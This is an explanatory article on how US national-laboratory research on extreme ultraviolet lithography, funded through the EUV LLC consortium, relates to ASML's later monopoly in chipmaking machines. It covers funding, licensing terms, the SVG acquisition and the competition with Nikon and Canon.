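# EUV LLC: how US national laboratory research led to a Dutch monopoly in chipmaking machines

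## What EUV LLC was and who paid for the research

Intel and two other American chipmakers formed the company EUV LLC in 1997 to pay three US national laboratories to develop extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, the method now used to print the most advanced computer chips. The laboratories had a prototype machine running by 2001, but the Dutch company ASML is now the only one that sells production machines.

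Many commentators, often drawing on Chris Miller's book *Chip War*, conclude that the United States gave away a technology its taxpayers had funded, that this gift created ASML's monopoly, and that Washington lost control of a machine on which every advanced chip depends. These claims all depend on an assumption about where the technology came from and who paid for it.

### How EUV lithography works

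A chip begins as a disc of silicon called a wafer. The factory coats it with photoresist, a chemical that changes when light strikes it. Light passes through a mask, a plate that carries the circuit pattern, and lenses shrink the pattern and project it onto the wafer. A developing liquid washes away part of the resist, and etching cuts the exposed pattern into the layer beneath. The factory repeats this cycle dozens of times to build a chip.

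How fine a line the machine can print depends on a short formula:

smallest feature = k₁ × wavelength ÷ NA

NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather. The factor k₁ covers everything else about the process and falls as engineers improve it. The laboratories' prototype used light of 13.4 nanometres (billionths of a metre), an NA of 0.1 and a k₁ of 0.52, which gives about 70 nanometres. To print the same lines at the same k₁ with 193-nanometre light, the shortest wavelength of the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, the optics would need an NA of 1.43, but no lens working in air can exceed 1. Engineers later printed much finer lines with DUV light than this calculation implies, which few expected in 1997. Gordon Moore, Intel's co-founder, told reporters on Intel's *Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography Conference Call* (1997) that the older optics could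 probably reach 130 nanometres but probably not 100.

Nearly everything absorbs EUV light, which has a wavelength of about 13.5 nanometres, including glass and air. The machine therefore has to work in a vacuum and steer the light with mirrors, and the mask has to be a mirror too. A single polished surface reflects very little EUV light that hits it head-on, so each mirror is a stack of alternating molybdenum and silicon layers, each less than 4 nanometres thick and spaced so that their faint reflections add up. Researchers settled on 13.5 nanometres because these mirrors reflect best there, according to *Hiroo Kinoshita*, Hecht's (2023) profile of the Japanese pioneer of the method. Each mirror still reflects only about 70% of the light, so about 1.4% is left after a dozen reflections (0.7 to the power of 12), which is why the light source has been so difficult to develop. Today's machines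 make the light by firing a laser at 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second.

### Where the idea came from

Early in the 1980s, Jim Underwood and Troy Barbee reported multilayer mirrors that worked at extreme ultraviolet wavelengths, then called soft X-rays. Researchers mostly had telescopes and microscopes in mind for them, but Hiroo Kinoshita, an engineer at the Japanese telephone company NTT, read the paper and saw a way to print chips. He tested such mirrors and focused an image with them, but when he presented the result to the Japan Society of Applied Physics in 1986, the audience did not believe him.

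Americans at AT&T's Bell Laboratories had a similar idea and a similar reception. They took a proposal to the US government in 1986, according to *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024), a policy brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The brief says the reviewers replied that silicon chips would never need features as small as 0.1 micron (100 nanometres), which is far larger than the features on today's chips.

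The national laboratories became involved slightly later, in 1988, when researchers in the laser-fusion programme at Lawrence Livermore, a nuclear weapons laboratory in California, built on Kinoshita's work and proposed a complete printing system. Sandia, a second weapons laboratory, then joined Bell Labs to demonstrate a system with a laser-driven light source. Defence research had already given Livermore expertise in reflective coatings and Sandia new ways of generating the light.

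Some official accounts oversimplify the invention of EUV technology. *Cooperative Research and Development Agreements and Semiconductor Technology* (Schacht and McLoughlin, 1998), a briefing for Congress, attributes its creation to the Energy Department's laboratories in the late 1980s, under the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's missile-defence programme. Much of the American hardware and expertise did come from there. But Kinoshita, who worked for a Japanese telephone company, was the first person to show an EUV image for lithography, and Livermore's team built on his work. In 1993 he also organised a US-Japan meeting on the subject that drew about 50 researchers.

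The same year, the field took the name "extreme ultraviolet" at the suggestion of Richard Freeman, a Bell Labs manager who later ran the laboratories' joint programme. X-ray lithography, a different method that IBM and NTT had pursued for years, had a poor reputation, and the new name sounded like the next step after deep ultraviolet. In 1994 the Energy Department began funding a national EUV programme at Livermore, Sandia, Lawrence Berkeley and Bell Labs.

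Federal funding for the research ended as the Department of Energy cut its budget and Congress declined to support the work. Energy Secretary Federico Peña said in September 1997 that the funding had stopped about a year and a half earlier, which puts the end in early 1996. Intel provided money that year to keep the teams together. Intel co-founder Gordon Moore said the programme "would otherwise have fallen off the laboratory's plate."

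### The 1997 agreement

The companies could not hire a federal laboratory as they would a contractor, so they used a cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA. Congress created this type of contract in 1986 and extended it in 1989 to laboratories that contractors run for the Energy Department. Under a CRADA, the laboratory may take money, staff and equipment from a private partner and contribute its own staff and equipment, but it may not give the partner federal money.

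Intel searched for partners for half a year or more before Motorola and Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) signed up, according to Dunn's 1997 trade-press commentary, *The EUV-LLC and the systems integration question*. Caution was reasonable, since a task force convened in 1997 by SEMATECH, the American chip industry's research consortium, ranked EUV fourth among the candidates to replace conventional optics, behind methods using X-rays, electrons and ions. Schacht and McLoughlin date the signing of the agreement to March 1997, and Moore and Peña announced it that September. Micron and the German firm Infineon joined in early 2000 and IBM in 2001. ASML came in under a separate agreement in 1999, and the laboratories' 2001 announcements do not list it as a member of the consortium.

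The companies were to invest $250 million over three years, then the largest private investment in any Energy Department research agreement. According to Peña, $130 million would cover the laboratories' expenses, and the other $120 million would be in materials, equipment and the companies' own personnel. People often describe the whole $250 million as paid to the laboratories, as Schacht and McLoughlin do. Moore declined to disclose how much each company was putting in. The timetable slipped, and by the time the prototype was ready, officials were describing the $250 million as covering 1997 to 2002. Sandia Lab News' *EUVL CRADA extended to 2005* reports that the partners then authorised up to $65 million more.

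The three laboratories presented themselves as one Virtual National Laboratory so that the consortium could settle contracts, costs and access in a single negotiation. This was a management arrangement with no legal standing. Sandia and Livermore each received 45% of the money and Berkeley 10%. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Extreme Ultra Violet Lithography (EUVL) Milestone Celebration Background*, Sandia developed the light source, refined the photoresist and assembled the machine. Livermore handled the mirror coatings, the testing of the optics and the inspection for defects. Berkeley measured components with its Advanced Light Source, a synchrotron (a ring-shaped particle accelerator) that produces very bright EUV light. Outside firms made many of the parts, including Tinsley, which polished mirrors, and TRW, which built lasers. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's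 *New chip technology wins support of semiconductor community* (2008), about 175 laboratory scientists, engineers and technicians worked on the project at its peak. Livermore's researchers contributed to at least 50 patents.

Control of those patents matters a good deal to the charge of a giveaway, and the sources do not quite agree on who had it. VerWey writes that Intel's money bought the rights to all the EUV intellectual property the project generated, while the Energy Department kept royalty-free use for defence. Freeman, who had negotiated for the laboratories, described narrower rights on the 1997 call, saying that the companies received exclusive use of the inventions in the field of EUV and that whatever was not unique to EUV went back to the laboratories for their own research. *Foreign Participation in US-Funded R&D* (Borrus, 1998), a draft paper by a co-director of the Berkeley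 Roundtable on the International Economy, adds that the consortium would license, for a negotiated fee, the underlying technology that the laboratories had already developed with federal money.

Freeman's account of the terms deserves more weight because he was present when they were negotiated. The difference mattered little to a firm that wanted to build an EUV machine, because it needed EUV LLC's permission either way. EUV LLC's member companies meant to profit from this control through royalties on machines that used the licensed technology and discounts on the machines they bought themselves.

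The government kept some rights to the inventions. Under the Energy Department's model CRADA, which Schacht and McLoughlin describe, it keeps a permanent, free licence to use every invention for its own purposes, or to have someone else use it on the government's behalf. It also keeps "march-in rights", which let the department require an invention's owner to license it to others in exceptional circumstances, such as a health or safety need or a partner's breach of the agreement. Neither right would by itself produce an American machine maker.

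### What the prototype could do

On 11 April 2001 the partners unveiled the Engineering Test Stand, a ten-ton machine about ten feet tall, at Sandia's site in Livermore. Chuck Gwyn, who managed the programme for EUV LLC, told the press, "We have proven that EUV lithography works."

They had, in the sense Gwyn probably meant. *System Integration and Performance of the EUV Engineering Test Stand* (Tichenor, Ray-Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2001) describes the machine shortly before the unveiling. A laser struck a jet of xenon gas to make the light, and four mirrors shrank the mask's pattern to a quarter of its size. The machine printed lines 100 nanometres wide. The platforms that carried the mask and the wafer floated on magnets and held still to within 2 to 6 nanometres, inside the limit of 10. The laboratories were still assembling and aligning a second, better set of mirrors, which they planned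 to install later that year. The shape of those mirrors generally met a target average error of a quarter of a nanometre across the surface. The programme had needed errors three to five times smaller than optics makers could achieve in 1996.

The same paper shows how far the machine was from a product. The wafer stood still for the 100-nanometre images, whereas a production machine moves the mask and wafer past the light in step. The machine could not reach its design resolution of 70 nanometres until it had the better mirrors. The light was also dim: the first images used a 40-watt laser, and the xenon turned about 0.1% of its energy into EUV light, so the source emitted about 40 milliwatts, some of which was then lost at the mirrors. TRW's much larger laser could put 1,500 watts on the target, which would yield around 9 watts of EUV light at about 0.6%, the best conversion rate the team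 had measured with a xenon jet. Cymer, a Californian light-source maker, passed 10 watts in 2013, which was still far less than a factory needs.

The partners were open about all of this. Gwyn said the next step was to hand the technology to equipment makers, and the partners extended the agreement partly to raise the machine's throughput and cut its cost of ownership. But in 2001 the consortium expected chips made with EUV in 2005 or 2006, and the first products did not reach customers until 2019. As late as 2008, Paul Mirkarimi, a Livermore materials scientist who had worked on the masks, put the odds of EUV ever producing chips at 50-50. The American programme could give ASML a demonstration that the physics worked and a great deal of know-how, but no factory could have used the technology as it stood.

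### How much of the money was public

*Partners Unveil First Extreme Ultraviolet Chip-making Machine*, Sandia National Laboratories' announcement of the prototype, says private funding covered "100 percent" of the research from 1997 to early 2002. That looks right for the project's running costs, but it leaves out facilities the companies did not have to build, such as Berkeley's synchrotron, which the Energy Department's Office of Science supported. It also leaves out everything before 1996.

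Borrus puts the private investment at about $225 million, seven times the associated federal funding. That implies roughly $32 million of public money, or one eighth of the total. The figures came from EUV LLC, which had an interest in making the public share look small, and Borrus does not explain what "associated" covers.

The share grows quickly under a wider definition. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, estimated that it spent $1 billion on advanced lithography between 1991 and 2005. Only part of that can have gone to EUV, because several rival methods were also being developed. The percentages in the table are only illustrative, and if Borrus's $32 million already contains some DARPA money, the later rows include that money twice.

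| What counts as public money | Public | Private | Public share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associated federal funding, from Borrus | $32 million | $225 million | 12% |
| The same, plus 5% of DARPA's spending | $82 million | $225 million | 27% |
| The same, plus 10% | $132 million | $225 million | 37% |
| The same, plus 25% | $282 million | $225 million | 56% |
| The same, plus all of it | $1,032 million | $225 million | 82% |

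Public funding exceeds private funding if EUV accounts for more than about a fifth of DARPA's total. But a fair count would also have to include more private spending. VerWey reports that Intel's chief executive, Andy Grove, approved $200 million for EUV research in 1992. If none of that overlaps with Intel's later payments to the consortium, adding it lowers the public share in the 10% row from 37% to 24%.

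It is even harder to decide how much of the spending on laser-fusion and missile-defence research to count as a cost of EUV. The government funded that research to get lasers, coatings and measuring techniques for weapons work, and lithography was a by-product. It makes sense to count some of the spending, though not all of it, because the results of that research were the reason Intel went to these laboratories.

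The term "taxpayer-funded" suits American EUV research up to 1996, apart from what Bell Labs and Intel spent themselves, but it is a poor description of the project that produced the prototype. The early public spending raised a fair question about what taxpayers would get back. Solid State Technology's *Industry funds DOE lithography development* (1997) reports that Peña, asked about the millions spent before EUV LLC existed, admitted that taxpayers would see no direct return. Jerry Sanders, AMD's chief executive, answered that successful American chip companies would pay a lot of tax.

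## Who was allowed to use the results, and on what terms

Federal law aimed to give taxpayers an indirect return through factories and jobs in the United States. Whether the government "gave the technology away" depends on how it applied that law and which decision the phrase refers to. The laboratories published much of their research, and EUV LLC was to license the patents for a fee. The Energy Department let ASML take part in 1999 in return for promises. In 2001 the government let ASML buy Silicon Valley Group (SVG), a Californian company whose lithography division was the main American candidate to build EUV machines.

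Publication came closest to giving the results away, but Japan had as much access to it as the Netherlands did. From 1999 the field held an annual workshop that rotated between the United States, Japan and Europe. VerWey counts 1,035 publications cited in a standard handbook on EUV, the vast majority from 1997 onward. Nikon and Canon, the Japanese firms that dominated lithography, could read this research, but neither ever sold a production EUV machine.

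### The US-benefit condition

Under the Stevenson-Wydler Technology Innovation Act of 1980, as later amended, a laboratory director choosing CRADA partners must "give preference" to businesses located in the United States that agree to manufacture the resulting products substantially there. The Act does not bar foreign firms, but if a foreign company or government controls the applicant, the director must also consider whether the foreign government lets Americans enter similar agreements.

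The Energy Department's own policy, which dates from 1993, explained how a partner could qualify without an American factory. It allowed exceptions for companies that made "contractual commitments to appropriate alternative benefits to the U.S. economy." The department's model CRADA still named US manufacturing and jobs as the preferred benefit. But Schacht and McLoughlin reproduce its list of alternatives, which is generous:

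- investment in US plant and equipment
- new or better jobs in the United States
- a more skilled domestic workforce
- further development of the technology in the United States
- reinvestment of profits in the domestic economy
- exports and foreign royalties that help the balance of payments
- recognition of taxpayers' support, worth as much to them as US manufacture would have been
- licence terms that seek to maximise the benefit to taxpayers

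Almost any foreign company with American customers could offer something on this list, so officials had a lot of discretion. VerWey describes the "net U.S. benefit" clause in the EUV agreement more strictly, as essentially a commitment to use the technology to support US manufacturing.

The CRADA procedure did not require Congress to approve the licences, though people often say it did. Wikipedia's article on EUV, as quoted in usrnm's *Dutch Align with US Export Controls on Some ASML Chip Tools* (2025), an online discussion thread, refers to "approval by DOE and Congress." Under the procedure, the laboratories negotiated an agreement, and the Energy Department's headquarters then had 90 days to review the statement of work and 30 days to review the agreement itself. Congress could have changed the law or put pressure on the department, and Schacht and McLoughlin wrote their briefing to help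 members decide whether to intervene. But Ernest Moniz, the under secretary of energy, set out the terms for ASML in 1999.

### Why Intel did not want to rely on SVG

American companies made very few lithography machines by the time EUV LLC was looking for someone to build its own.

| Company | Share of world market, from Schacht and McLoughlin | Share in 1996, from Borrus |
|---|---|---|
| Nikon (Japan) | 50% | 45–50% |
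| Canon (Japan) | 29% | about 25% |
| ASML (Netherlands) | 10% | about 20% |
| US firms | under 10% in total | SVG under 5% |

The two sets of figures disagree about ASML, which was growing quickly, but both give the Japanese firms at least 70% of the market.

SVG had a small market share, but it led in machines using 193-nanometre light, the most advanced of the time. SEMATECH had helped it acquire its lithography business from Perkin-Elmer, which kept the know-how under American ownership. But SVG was a small company, and in 1997 it had not yet shown that it could increase production quickly. It lost money in 1998 and again in 1999, when Intel accounted for about 56% of its sales.

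Intel would have taken a large risk by making SVG the only source of a machine it expected to need for every future generation of chips. Borrus points out that the arrangement might also have hurt SVG, by overstretching its production or driving customers to rival technologies with more than one supplier. Bob Richardson, a vice president at SVG, did not accept that his company was too small. He told Dunn that it would be "plenty big enough to supply the tools by the time the market evolves."

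The chipmakers had little reason to care about a second supplier's nationality. Dunn thought they would happily buy from the United States, Japan "or Mars" if the machines arrived on time and worked.

### The dispute over foreign firms

After Peña announced the agreement in September 1997, the first question he faced was how he would stop it from entrenching Japanese dominance in lithography. According to Dunn, his position was that EUV LLC would offer licences to everyone on equal terms, but that any foreign company would have to manufacture in the United States for the first two years. The consortium itself required that its members receive the first machines.

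By January 1998 EUV LLC was negotiating with several equipment makers, including Nikon. Critics in Washington objected that Nikon, with half the world market, might take technology developed with taxpayers' money back to Japan and drive its American competitors out of business. They wanted US equipment makers to be at least the main beneficiaries, and some wanted the government to amend the agreement.

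Art Zafiropoulo, president of the American equipment maker Ultratech Stepper, proposed an alternative in which US firms would own a second company. It would develop a prototype, then sell shares to the public to fund mass production. The Commerce Department took the general idea seriously enough to host a forum on a possible US lithography consortium, together with the Energy and Defense Departments and the White House. Industry experts estimated at the time that the world market for EUV technology could reach $18–25 billion by 2012. These efforts never produced a commercial American EUV machine.

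Zafiropoulo warned that turning to foreign companies would begin the "ultimate destruction" of American lithography and potentially of the rest of the US chip-equipment industry. He had an interest in the outcome, since Ultratech hoped to use EUV to return to the leading edge of lithography. He was right about leading-edge lithography but not about the rest of the industry, where Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA are still major suppliers.

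Supporters of the consortium answered that it had followed the law, that it could choose the best manufacturer because it was paying for the research, and that the manufacturing condition and export controls dealt with the risks. Schacht and McLoughlin leaned somewhat towards this view. They thought it nearly impossible to keep technology inside national borders and warned that telling manufacturers which suppliers to use could be "fruitless or even deleterious."

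Borrus made the most careful case for admitting ASML. He accepted that foreign companies on average contribute less to the American economy than American ones, and that ASML did little in the United States beyond sales and service. He therefore wanted ASML to earn admission by integrating the licensed technology in the United States, making a reasonable share of the machines there, buying a reasonable share of licensed components there, or licensing its improvements back to the Americans. ASML had reportedly already offered to do the integration work in the United States and, if the machines sold, to build those for its US customers there too.

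In return, Borrus expected ASML to bring expertise in moving wafers through a machine quickly, weaken the Japanese duopoly, and carry American technical standards to its customers abroad. He thought ASML was a better partner than a dominant firm from a more closed market because the Netherlands was an open economy and a close ally.

Borrus saw that ASML might crowd out SVG. He argued that the United States would still benefit if only one of them survived, because ASML would be manufacturing there too. The weakness in his argument is that most of this benefit would disappear if ASML won and did not keep its manufacturing promises.

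*National Technology Policy in Global Markets* (Linden, Mowery and Ziedonis, 2000) judged the EUV project much better designed and managed than earlier CRADAs, but concluded that it showed how hard it is to balance political and economic goals in such a programme. The decision on foreign firms supports that conclusion, because Intel wanted whichever firm could deliver a machine soonest, while officials had to answer for the effect on American equipment makers.

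In February 1999 the Energy Department approved ASML's participation, which Intel had pushed for, and ASML signed its contract that June, according to Photonics Online's *ASML Joins EUV-LLC Team* (1999). The government did not let EUV LLC license its technology to any Japanese lithography company. EUV LLC's former head later wrote that the consortium's failure to foresee this restriction had prevented robust competition in EUV.

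The refusal is evidence against the view that the US gave the technology away. Officials withheld it from the two largest lithography companies in the world, even though including them would have given Intel more suppliers to choose from. But the German chipmaker Infineon negotiated access in 2000 after offering $10 million, over the Commerce Department's objections.

### What became of ASML's promises

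ASML promised to build a factory in the United States, comparable to its factory in the Netherlands, and to set up an American research centre. It also promised to buy 55% of certain components from American suppliers and to share results from EUCLIDES, the European EUV programme it led. A 1999 report in the trade paper EE Times, reproduced in usrnm's thread, quotes Moniz on some of the details. The factory was to supply all of ASML's US sales, but ASML had to build it only "if the EUV technology proves viable."

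ASML did acquire an American factory, though not in the way Moniz described. According to Winston, who writes the newsletter *Frontier*, ASML gained a site in Wilton, Connecticut, when it bought SVG in 2001, and still runs it. By 2002 it was manufacturing both there and at its headquarters in Veldhoven. But ASML assembles its EUV machines in Veldhoven, including those for American customers, so no American factory supplies all of its US sales.

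ASML came closer to keeping the promise of a research centre. It does a lot of engineering in Wilton and in San Diego, where Cymer develops the light sources for its EUV machines. ASML got both sites by buying American companies, so much of the work would have been in the United States anyway. Still, it has kept the work there for many years, which carries some weight under the Energy Department's list of alternative benefits.

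People cite the 55% promise most, but accounts of it conflict. VerWey writes that it applied to the components of ASML's future commercial EUV systems, without limiting it to any market. Hacker, in *How ASML took over the world*, writes that it applied only to systems sold in the United States and that nobody ever enforced it. Neither quotes the contract. VerWey relies on trade-press reports from 1999 and 2000, while Hacker gives no source. Hacker's version is still plausible, because the factory was meant to supply American customers and a components rule for the same machines would make sense.

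In practice the two versions may not have differed much. ASML does not design a separate machine for American customers, so its machines in Arizona and Taiwan have the same mirrors from Zeiss and lasers from Trumpf, both German companies.

Hacker also reports that 80% of ASML's spending on suppliers goes to companies in Europe and the Middle East, which leaves at most 20% for the United States and Asia combined. This figure isn't conclusive, because it covers all of ASML's products and probably leaves out much of the value Cymer adds, since ASML owns Cymer. Even so, EUV machines seem unlikely to be 55% American by value.

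ASML's promise to share European results is the hardest to assess. ASML's *Making EUV* says that EUCLIDES "joined forces" with EUV LLC in 1999. VerWey describes a commitment to share the technology itself, but in Moniz's weaker wording, ASML would "help facilitate periodic reviews" between EUCLIDES members and US manufacturers. A company could hold many such reviews without sharing much that its competitors could use.

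The long delay before EUV reached the market probably weakened these promises more than anything else. EUV LLC ceased operations in 2004, 15 years before the first products with EUV-made chips, and nobody seems to have planned for such a long wait. The Energy Department's march-in rights might have given it some leverage, but US patents last 20 years from filing, so by 2019 those filed in the programme's first two years had expired or were about to.

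### The purchase of SVG

ASML announced in October 2000 that it would buy SVG. At the time, ASML was the second-largest lithography company and SVG the fourth-largest, and the purchase put ASML ahead of Nikon and Canon. According to VerWey, Intel had once wanted two suppliers but had decided it could not rely on SVG to deliver an EUV machine, and it lobbied for the sale.

Reported prices for ASML's purchase of SVG range from $1.2 billion, in Bruns (2001), *ASML sells Tinsley to SSG Precision Optronics*, to $1.6 billion. The figures probably differ because ASML's share price fell. ASML was paying 1.286 of its own shares for each SVG share, and the value of that offer fell by about a third between the end of September and late December 2000.

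The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), the government body that reviews foreign takeovers for security risks, began a 45-day investigation in March 2001. ASML's *Presidential review required for approval of the merger* (2001) explains that when the investigation period ended in April, the case went to the President, who had 15 days to decide. ASML and the committee reached an agreement on 3 May.

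The committee's main concern was SVG's subsidiary Tinsley. Tinsley had polished mirrors for the EUV prototype, but the Pentagon was worried about its work for spy satellites. ASML agreed to make a good-faith effort to sell Tinsley within six months or else run it under government restrictions. Tinsley's revenue was about $17 million a year, or 2% of SVG's total, according to ASML's *ASM Lithography and Silicon Valley Group receive CFIUS approval* (2001). In December 2001, ASML sold it to SSG Precision Optronics, a Massachusetts company that made optics for use in space.

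ASML also agreed to maintain operations in the United States. Its chief executive said many of the requirements matched what the company had wanted to do anyway, which suggests they did not constrain it much. About half of the merged company's 7,500 employees were to be in the United States. By the end of 2002, however, ASML had announced plans to sell one of SVG's other businesses and close another.

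The review therefore protected a small defence supplier and allowed the sale of the lithography business. VerWey writes that the last American lithography-tool supplier ceased to exist with the sale. That is slightly overstated, because Ultratech still made machines for less demanding work, but no American company remained at the leading edge.

ASML signed its own contract with EUV LLC two years before it bought SVG, so the people in usrnm's thread who believe it got its rights to EUV through the purchase are mistaken. The purchase did remove the other company that might have turned the programme's results into a product, and allowing it is the government decision that critics have the best reason to regret. But "gave away" is still the wrong description, because SVG's shareholders sold their company and the government chose not to stop them.

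### Taking a stake instead

In December 2025 the US Commerce Department tried a different arrangement, signing a nonbinding letter of intent to invest up to $150 million in xLight, an American start-up, in exchange for a stake in the company. xLight is developing a more powerful light source for EUV machines. The source is a free-electron laser, which uses a particle accelerator to produce light.

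A shareholding avoids some of the problems with ASML's promises. The government doesn't have to count components, and it still profits if production moves abroad or a foreign company buys the firm at a good price. Hacker puts ASML's market value at over $400 billion. If the Energy Department had obtained 1% of ASML in 1999 and avoided any dilution since, its stake would now be worth more than $4 billion, or about 125 times the $32 million of federal funding implied by Borrus's figures. This calculation relies on hindsight, because most of the methods competing to replace conventional lithography in 1999 failed, and a government that had bought into all of them would have ended up with many worthless shares.

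The critics of 1998 mainly wanted American companies to build the machines, and a minority stake does not ensure that. Even if xLight succeeds, its laser will have to supply light to an EUV machine, and only ASML sells those. If the government wants the work to stay in the United States, it will have to write that into the final contract, with a deadline, someone to check on progress and a penalty for failure. Neither VerWey nor Hacker mentions any of these in describing what ASML promised in 1999.

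## Why ASML became the only maker

Access to the American laboratories' work helped ASML, but it was probably not the main cause of its monopoly, contrary to the second claim. Nikon, which the US government had kept out of EUV LLC, announced its own EUV machines in 2007, a year after ASML shipped its first prototypes. Nikon lost to ASML in the years that followed, when the work was mostly raising money, making the machines reliable and making the light source brighter.

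### Chris Miller's account

In 1992, Andy Grove reluctantly approved $200 million for EUV, a figure VerWey takes from *Chip War*. John Carruthers, Intel's head of research, had reviewed the ways of printing smaller features and concluded that Intel had to bet on EUV. According to Hecht, Grove pounded the table in anger and agreed only because Gordon Moore saw no alternative. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Introduction of ASML Equipment Changes Semiconductor Industry Trends*, Grove asked whether Carruthers really wanted $200 million for something that might be impossible, and Carruthers replied that this was what research meant. Hecht describes the proposal as a billion-dollar bet for the whole industry, so the $200 million may have been only Intel's initial share.

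Early in 2023, Miller told Nilay Patel on The Verge's podcast Decoder that much of the science came from California but no US firm could commercialise it. ASML could, because it already made older lithography machines. SVG made them too, so Miller's "no US firm" is a little too strong, though few customers would have trusted SVG with a project of this size. Marc Hijink, a Dutch journalist who has written a book on ASML, told Guo (2024), in *The strange way the world's fastest microchips are made*, that the US "dropped the ball on lithography."

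Intel's preference for ASML over the Japanese firms was partly political. VerWey, citing *Chip War*, writes that the American and Japanese chip industries were fierce competitors and both saw the Netherlands as neutral ground. Officials kept the Japanese firms out and attached conditions to ASML's entry. In VerWey's judgement, they were responding to the dispute over taxpayers' money rather than trying to protect a strategic technology.

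Miller gave Patel two reasons why only one company makes the machines. A new entrant has to spend billions of dollars before it can find out whether its product works, and engineers can learn much of what they need only by building and adjusting the machines. These reasons explain well why nobody has caught up with ASML, but not why ASML got ahead of Nikon, which had more sales and experience in the 1990s.

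### From a prototype to a factory

Many lithography methods have worked in a prototype but never run profitably in a factory. *How ASML Got EUV* (Potter, 2025) gives the example of electron-beam lithography. Researchers first printed with a beam of electrons in 1960, and IBM had 30 electron-beam systems installed by the 1980s. The method prints very fine features, but a single modern wafer takes many tens of hours, so chipmakers use it for masks and test pieces.

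EUV had to overcome the same obstacle. A factory machine has to expose a hundred or more wafers an hour, with little downtime, for years. Miller stressed the problem of downtime in an email interview with the economist Noah Smith, published on Noahpinion as *Chris Miller, historian and author of "Chip War"*. An EUV machine has about 100,000 parts. If each part failed once a year, something would break every five minutes. For the machine to run a week between failures, the average part would have to last about 1,900 years.

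ASML assigned a small team to build a prototype in 2001 and shipped two in 2006, one to IMEC, a Belgian research centre, and one to a state university college in Albany, New York. Hacker calls these machines commercially useless because they were so slow and broke down so often. A pre-production model followed in 2010 and a production model in 2013, but customers needed another six years to bring out products because they had to develop masks, photoresists and design software for the machine. Jos Benschop, who started ASML's EUV programme, had predicted volume production in 2006.

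### What ASML owed to EUV LLC

The consortium changed ASML's plans. In 1999 ASML was also developing a machine that printed with electrons, through a joint venture with the American company Applied Materials. It closed the venture in early 2001, less than two years after joining EUV LLC, saying that EUV was faster and would last for more generations of chips. In *Are there no more wavelengths?*, Hutcheson (2026), a veteran analyst of the chip industry, writes that ASML had to be "dragged kicking and screaming" to EUV and that it never stole the technology, since nobody else wanted it by then.

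That exaggerates ASML's reluctance. ASML hired Benschop in 1997 to begin its EUV work, and the next year it formed EUCLIDES with Zeiss and Oxford Instruments, a British maker of synchrotrons. It did both before it had any access to EUV LLC. The European Commission helped pay for EUCLIDES. Dutch researchers had projected EUV images as early as 1990, and Zeiss had hosted Europe's first EUV workshop in 1995. ASML seems to have been hedging in the late 1990s, as most of the industry was, and what it learned from the Americans probably helped it choose.

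ASML's machines also differed from the American laboratories' prototype in their optics and light source. ASML expected the optics to be the hardest part, and it got them from Zeiss, which made early breakthroughs in mirror coatings in 2000 with Fraunhofer, a German research institute. By 2013 ASML and Zeiss had worked on EUV optics for 20 years. ASML sold Tinsley, the company that polished the prototype's mirrors, within months of acquiring it. The prototype made its light from xenon, while ASML's machines use tin, which came last when researchers in the consortium first ranked six candidates.

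### How Nikon and Canon dropped out

EUV LLC's former head, who knew the programme better than almost anyone, blamed the lack of competition on the exclusion of Japanese firms. By 2003 the trade press was describing Japan's EUV effort as catching up. But Japan was not completely cut off. Its own consortium began closer technical exchanges with EUV LLC in 2001 and reported a prototype in 2002. Intel clearly still wanted a second supplier. It bought $90 million of Nikon's bonds in 2003, partly to get Nikon fully committed to EUV, and was due to receive one of the two machines Nikon announced in 2007.

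The Japanese firms had also backed the wrong technologies. Canon spent heavily on X-ray lithography before giving it up in 2001. Nikon pursued lithography with electrons until 2005 and, for the generation before EUV, tried to replace 193-nanometre light with 157-nanometre light. Ordinary glass absorbs that wavelength, so Nikon had to make lenses from calcium fluoride, a brittle crystal that is expensive to polish and cracks easily when heated.

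On the advice of Burn Lin, a researcher at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, ASML kept the 193-nanometre light but put a layer of water between the lens and the wafer. Water has a refractive index of about 1.44 at this wavelength, so it raises the limit on the numerical aperture from 1 in air to about 1.44. For resolution, this is equivalent to using light of 193 ÷ 1.44 = 134 nanometres in air. ASML's change therefore allowed finer resolution than the 157-nanometre machine, and it was cheaper.

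ASML also sold a machine with two tables, so it could measure one wafer while printing another. The company had 53% of the lithography market by the time Nikon abandoned 157-nanometre light in 2005, and two thirds by 2010. Hacker reports that ASML could charge $55 million for a machine when Nikon's equivalent cost $30 million.

These sales paid for ASML's EUV research and protected the company from EUV's delays. Potter quotes an industry joke, Sturtevant's Law, that the end of optical lithography is always six or seven years away. Each time engineers extended the older method, chipmakers had less need of EUV. A company that depended on EUV alone would have run out of money, but ASML also sold the optical machines whose improvement delayed EUV.

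Nikon and Canon had less to spend, and the cost of EUV was rising. In 2001 toolmakers were quoting $15–20 million for a future EUV machine, but ASML's first pre-production model in 2010 cost $120 million. Canon left the race in 2009. VerWey dates Nikon's exit to 2011, while Hacker points to its 2013 annual report, in which Nikon admitted that its EUV work had not gone to plan. Nikon was a capable company, and ASML and Zeiss had paid it $145 million in 2004 to settle a patent dispute, but it had fallen too far behind in the business that was funding EUV.

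### The light source

ASML had no serious competitor after Nikon left, but it still had no machine that a factory could use profitably. The mirrors worked, but the light source was too dim, so each wafer needed a long exposure and an expensive machine produced few chips. Benschop recalled that customers "practically crucified" ASML at a conference for missing its own light-source targets.

ASML worked with possible suppliers in the Netherlands, Japan and the United States before choosing Cymer's design. In it, a nozzle fires tin droplets about 30 micrometres across, narrower than a hair, through a vacuum. A laser turns each droplet into plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms lose electrons, and the plasma gives off EUV light. A curved mirror gathers the light and sends it into the rest of the machine.

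At first the laser hit each tin droplet with a single strong pulse. A round droplet is a small target, and the pulse mostly heated the side facing the laser. Much of the tin never became plasma, and some of it sprayed onto the mirror. Cymer's engineers added a weaker pulse just before the main one to flatten the droplet into a disc. The disc catches more of the main pulse, so the same laser produces more light and less debris.

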